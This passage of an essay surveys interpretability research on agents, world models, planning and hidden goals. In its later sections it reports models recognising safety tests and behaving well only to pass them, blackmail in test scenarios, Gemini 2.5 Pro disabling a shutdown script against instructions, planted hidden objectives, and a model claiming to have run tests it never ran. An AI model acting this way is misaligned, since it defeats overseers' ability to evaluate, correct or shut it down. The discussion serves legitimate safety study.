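Theorists have made more progress on another part of Kosoy's informal definition of an agent, the model of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a system that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, where the agent can see which state it is in. The agent is given a goal, which is a sequence of up to *n* things to bring about or a choice between such sequences. The only assumption about the agent is that, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

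The proof recovers the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose that a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The agent must use its first action to commit to one of two goals for its next 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A good agent picks "more than" when *k* is 10 and "at most" when *k* is 50. It switches at around 30, so an observer who sees only its choices can work out the probability. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a full model. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

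*√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]*.

With *P* = 0.3, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, that is about 0.07. With *n* = 10,001, it is about 0.007.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent can be optimal while its policy gives no information about the environment's transition probabilities.

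The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, and to agents that see only part of their environment. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires *δ* to be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, so less general agents must have world models too.

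These results give our researcher good reason to expect a world model, but they don't show where in the network to look for it. The method recovers the model from the agent's policy, not from its activations, and Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, the fact that the door opens 30 per cent of the time might be spread across hundreds of separate habits rather than stored in one place.

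The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given. Richens and colleagues write that a world model and a goal determine a policy, that a goal can be inferred from a policy and a world model, and that a world model can be inferred from a policy and a goal. Someone studying an unfamiliar network has only the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann thought that situation was hopeless. If the system follows instructions, she could perhaps give it goals, extract its world model, and use that to infer its goals when nobody is instructing it. This would depend on the system trying to do what she asked, which a deceptive system might not do.

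### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that, unlike ADAM, comes with algorithms for computing it. Roughly, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that people can predict its decisions by assuming it optimises for that goal. A mouse that wanders a maze at random gets the lowest score for wanting cheese, and one that always takes the best route to the cheese gets the highest.

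In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this sort can be objective. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. Behaviour often fits several of these goals equally well, so the score depends on which ones the observer thought to include. Rajcic and Søgaard think a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

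ADAM partly answers this, because it covers every computable goal and has a rule for choosing among them. But changing the programming language can shift its scores by a constant, and two similar goals might differ by less than that. So ADAM can rule out the 1,000-bit goal in the example above and still fail to separate "help the user" from "seem helpful to the user", which is the kind of distinction safety may depend on.

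Rajcic and Søgaard are no more hopeful about finding goals by looking inside a network. They argue that a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow needn't represent cheese, and they cite research on mice which found cells that track progress through a task rather than a particular goal. They also argue that different networks may pursue the same goal in different ways. To test this last point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Another classifier, trained to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, did no better than chance.

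This experiment is weaker than the argument around it. Sorting data points into two classes barely counts as a goal, and raw weights are a poor place to look for one. In a two-layer network, multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by −2 and then by −3, so a classifier that looks at the weights separately may miss what is obvious from their combined effect. Interpretability researchers normally work with activations instead. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that their classifiers may be to blame, but they prefer the explanation that networks don't encode goals directly. They still accept some measurement but would rather watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, which brings back the problem that a system may behave differently once released.

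Other researchers would start with a working definition and test how useful it is. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) break agency down into how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose training a linear probe for each property, then steering the model's activations to increase or decrease it. They chose these properties because the literature on agency often discusses them, and they don't claim the list is complete. They haven't tested the proposal, and a probe for persistence might detect only the topic of the text. Experimenters could check this with existing tools, whereas nobody can yet run ADAM on a network.

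## How far has interpretability got without a formal theory?

Interpretability researchers have worked without a formal theory of agents, looking inside networks for plans, hidden goals and signs that a model detects when it is being tested. They have usually started from an everyday idea of each.

Many of them think this is the right order. They argue that researchers should follow up whatever helps them understand how networks work, and that better concepts will come out of that. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people knew what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. This argument is a little too easy, since supporters of almost any research, including Kosoy's, could make it. But interpretability experiments are at least quick, and they often prove people wrong. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*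 adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

Chris Olah, whose team spent years studying a single image classifier, has a more specific reason for optimism. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's 2019 account of his thinking, Olah imagines a reverse compiler that turns a network into code people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel (tens of millions of lines), but it would accurately represent the network.

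Olah also expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, at least for a while. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, perhaps because they don't have the capacity to represent the concepts they need clearly. Better ones have crisper concepts, and Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Beyond roughly human level, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien. If he is right, the method will get harder to apply to the systems Kosoy worries about most. Olah's evidence came from image classifiers, which don't obviously have goals, so it is hard to say whether goals get crisper too.

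### Studying "agentiness" without defining it

In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Baker, CatGoddess and Mayer (2022), three newcomers to alignment research, describe how they abandoned theory and proposed to study agency from the bottom up. Their first idea was a general method for finding exact definitions of concepts such as agency and optimisation. Their second was to improve information theory, possibly with infra-Bayesianism, the framework behind Kosoy's agent detector. They dropped this second idea when the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would solve alignment and they didn't have a good one.

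The third idea was an experiment to learn what kind of computation makes a system an agent. Training a language model further with reinforcement learning seems to make it more agentic, so the experiment would compare the model's weights before and after that training to see where they changed.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, doubted that this would work. In a comment on the post, he guessed that "agentiness" is a complicated large-scale property that depends on others, such as having goals or searching for plans, which nobody can define well enough to measure either. Training would change thousands of things at once, and without a definition the team couldn't tell a change in agency from a change in skill or goals, or from random drift.

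Garrett Baker replied that good definitions would help but that the team could learn something without them. The team planned to reset groups of the model's components to their values from before the training and see how its behaviour changed. A chess model, for example, might choose different moves or start making illegal ones, and the changes would hint at what those components did. "I don't think this requires rigorous operationalizations," Baker wrote. Bushnaq compared this to disturbing clumps of atoms in an early transistor calculator to find out how it divides, which won't help someone who hasn't noticed that the atoms form transistors and isn't sure how to divide on paper. Another reader asked how the team would measure agency, and nobody answered.

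Baker was right that resetting components can show what they do, but it can't show which of those effects count as agency, which is what the team wanted to know. Bushnaq suggested controls that don't need a formal theory. The team could retrain an agentic model towards a new goal that takes no new skills, to see what a change of goal looks like. They could also improve a model without reinforcement learning, to see what a change of skill looks like. Rough definitions of "goal" and "skill" would be enough to start with. Baker said the team had already considered such variations.

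Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin later made a similar comparison for reasoning instead of agency, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind. They measured how much the predictions of a model trained to reason at length and its base model differed at each word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *Σ p log(p/q)*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word. The divergence is zero when the models agree.

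The models mostly agreed. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider a step. When the researchers gave the base model the word "Wait", it could continue fairly well. So they guessed that the base model could already backtrack but couldn't identify when to do it. To test this, they generated the text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

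They did this without a theory of reasoning. But it is close to the lucky case Bushnaq allowed for, in which people can easily see the change they are looking for. Backtracking appears in the text, but a change in a model's goals might not.

Despite his objection, Bushnaq doesn't side with the agent theorists. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a 2023 debate, he argued that researchers should study the mathematics of a network without projecting onto it the concepts they expect to find. Similarly, someone who wants to understand a laptop from its processor should look for a way to translate the activity of all the transistors back into program code, rather than look for the Safari transistor.

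He thinks networks allow a similar translation because they do well on new data even when they have more weights than training examples. A function can only do that if it is simple in some sense, so the network should have a description much shorter than its list of weights. (Kosoy's agency measure relies on the same notion of simplicity.) Researchers could look for this description without knowing beforehand what the program looked like, for instance by looking for ways to divide the computation into parts that don't affect one another.

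Bushnaq's opponent, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, pointed out that researchers who studied the chess program AlphaZero had found human chess concepts in it but no new ones. He also thought that some knowledge, like a player's memorised endgames, may have no short description. Bushnaq proposed treating memorised facts as a database and concentrating on what triggers a lookup. He admitted that almost nobody had reverse-engineered a network to his satisfaction. The only exception he could think of was Nanda's work on a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 = 2.

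Bushnaq wants a theory of networks, rather than agents, before he looks for agency. Even with the translated program, our researcher would still have to recognise which part of it was a goal.

### Choosing targets by usefulness

Nanda no longer expects anyone to produce that program in time. In 2025, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. His team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and picks a *proxy task*, which stands in for the problem and can be measured on today's models. If the problem is finding hidden goals, for example, the proxy task might be to find a goal that other researchers have planted in a model. The team tries the simplest methods first, including just asking the model.

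The team's experience with sparse autoencoders had a lot to do with this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of patterns and rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that each pattern will be a recognisable feature. For the first half of 2024, the team worked on making the rewritten activations more accurate, but nobody could tell how much a slightly smaller error mattered. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't learn much from this work.

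Researchers learned more when they tried to use sparse autoencoders. These worked less well than linear probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but were good for generating ideas when researchers didn't know what was going on in a model.

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, for instance, were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. They came across features that seemed active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in the text, or only when it didn't. By steering with these features, they could get a model to invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or to say "I don't know" to an easy question.

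This counts against the claim that people can't learn what to look for by looking. Obeso and Ferrando didn't set out to find a sense of familiarity in a language model, but they could recognise it when they saw it because people know what it is like to have heard of someone. TsviBT's explorer lacked that advantage, having never heard of a hash table. If goals take a form that nobody has thought of, researchers might not recognise them even if a sparse autoencoder listed the relevant patterns.

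### Plans

Researchers have made more progress on planning, which is one part of Kosoy's informal definition of an agent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, carries out various tasks, including completing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

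When Anthropic's team looked at the start of the second line, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" was already active. According to Anthropic, the team had initially guessed that the model wrote without much forethought. Since it produces one word at a time, it could have got as far as "starving" and only then looked for a rhyme. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when the team suppressed the feature, the line ended with "jaguar". When they suppressed "rabbit" instead, it ended with "habit".

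The researchers needed only an everyday idea of planning for this result, in which the model chooses a later word in advance and writes towards it. Their first guess was wrong, so they weren't just projecting their expectations onto the network. *What's the Plan?* (2026) confirms the result with much simpler techniques that work on many models. Steering could change which rhyme a model went on to use or which answer it gave to a question.

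The plan is very short, though, and the prompt supplies the goal. Our researcher would learn that a language model can plan several words ahead, but not whether it ever plans for a goal of its own.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It began by defining planning as choosing an immediate action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions. Planning helps in Sokoban because the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Some game-playing programs, such as MuZero, plan using an explicit model of the world. The network in the study had no such model, but it behaved as if it planned.

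To test whether the network was planning internally, the researchers listed concepts that would be useful to a planner, such as the direction in which a box will later move. They then gathered three kinds of evidence that the network had learned these concepts and was using them, and concluded that it was planning.

This is roughly the procedure the theorists recommend, since the researchers decided what planning was before they searched for it. But they used the usual definition from reinforcement learning and didn't have to say what an agent is. The study also goes further than the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which implies that a capable agent has a model of the world but not that it plans with it. The researchers didn't have to find the network's goal, because they already knew it had learned to get boxes onto targets. They did have to guess the right concepts, which is easier for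 Sokoban than for a system that writes software or gives people advice.

### Hidden goals and test awareness

Olah's team used an *auditing game* to practise finding things they didn't already know about. One researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

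In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, some researchers used further training to give a language model a hidden objective, and others, who didn't know what it was, tried to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions that sparse autoencoders have proved useful for extracting a hidden goal, among other things.

This partly provides the independent check that Kosoy asked for, since the players can compare their answer with the objective that their colleagues planted. For their purposes, a goal is whatever the training was meant to instil. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Nanda's team similarly cautions that models deliberately given a bad trait may have quirks that other models don't share. And our researcher could succeed at the game and still not know whether an ordinary model has a hidden goal at all.

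Nanda's favourite example involves a model nobody had tampered with. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time. This turned out to be because it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress a model's awareness that it was being tested. They compared its activations on a prompt indicating that it was in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then steered the model by subtracting the difference. With this awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

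Again, an everyday concept was enough, and finding it took only one pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work people had put into them. Nanda concludes that the field's long effort to reach a near-complete understanding of networks was of no use here.

The 8 per cent is hard to interpret, however. The real figure could be higher, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because adding or subtracting a pattern may disturb the model in other ways and cause some of the bad behaviour. (Steering with random patterns of the same strength would help check this.) Several of the patterns the team tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone in the test scenarios, so the team had to keep experimenting. If researchers searched for a pattern that produced blackmail, they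 would probably find one and learn little from it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns against doing this. Even a reliable figure of 8 per cent would only measure the model's behaviour, without explaining what the model was trying to achieve.

Nanda's team has come closer to studying motives, using hardly any interpretability. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simulated computer terminal, gave it a series of maths problems, and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. A drive for self-preservation would explain this, but so would confusion about which instruction took priority.

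The team read what the model wrote before it acted, and its reasoning suggested that it was confused. They then added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model complied every time. A model determined to survive should have kept resisting, at least occasionally. This is a good example of testing a claim about goals with a rough idea of what a goal does. But a model that wanted to survive might also have complied if it suspected a test, so the argument depends on how well the researchers can rule that out.

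### Does a better score mean better understanding?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of how proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a set of examples where models think this, but miss any subtler deception. Researchers could therefore improve the score without understanding deception any better.

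If research is also judged only by its score, people may abandon work that explains a lot but doesn't beat prompting, which is easier than analysing a model's activations. Nanda's team replies that a proxy task can also test understanding. If researchers think they know why a model behaves deceptively, they can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then try that change.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, doesn't think this is ambitious enough. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares much safety work to fixing a program by changing settings until it runs, with no idea when it will break again. Kosoy makes much the same complaint about extrapolating without a theory, but Gao's remedy is to keep studying networks until people fully understand them.

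Gao admits that nobody has a fully rigorous definition of "full understanding", but argues that progress doesn't depend on one. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model chooses between two names in a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new models with very few connections. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of.

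A reader of Gao's post thought that full understanding was impossible, because AI systems absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Someone who wanted to answer just one question with certainty would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changed the answer. This is difficult because when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, and she may wrongly conclude that the disabled part did nothing.

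The same reader liked most of Gao's proposed projects, so the two sides may disagree more about what to promise than about what to do. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* questions what pragmatic interpretability can promise. Ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, whereas pragmatic interpretability seems only to make other safety methods work a bit better. Nanda would largely agree, since he doesn't expect interpretability to solve safety by itself.

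Neither side says much about where definitions should come from. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that experiments often rest on unexamined assumptions. For example, researchers use "feature" both for a pattern of activations and for the thing in the world that it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The two meanings raise different questions, and it is easy to answer one while believing you have answered the other. They also ask whether a language model has the kind of mental states that lying or deceiving requires.

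Philosophers can work on these questions without a mathematical theory of agents, but experimenters still have to address them. Nanda's team faced them when considering how to test lie detectors. The team would first need natural examples of models lying, such as a model claiming to have run tests it never ran, and good reason to think each case was deception and not a mistake. They think it would be reasonable to hold off on studying lie detection until someone has better examples.
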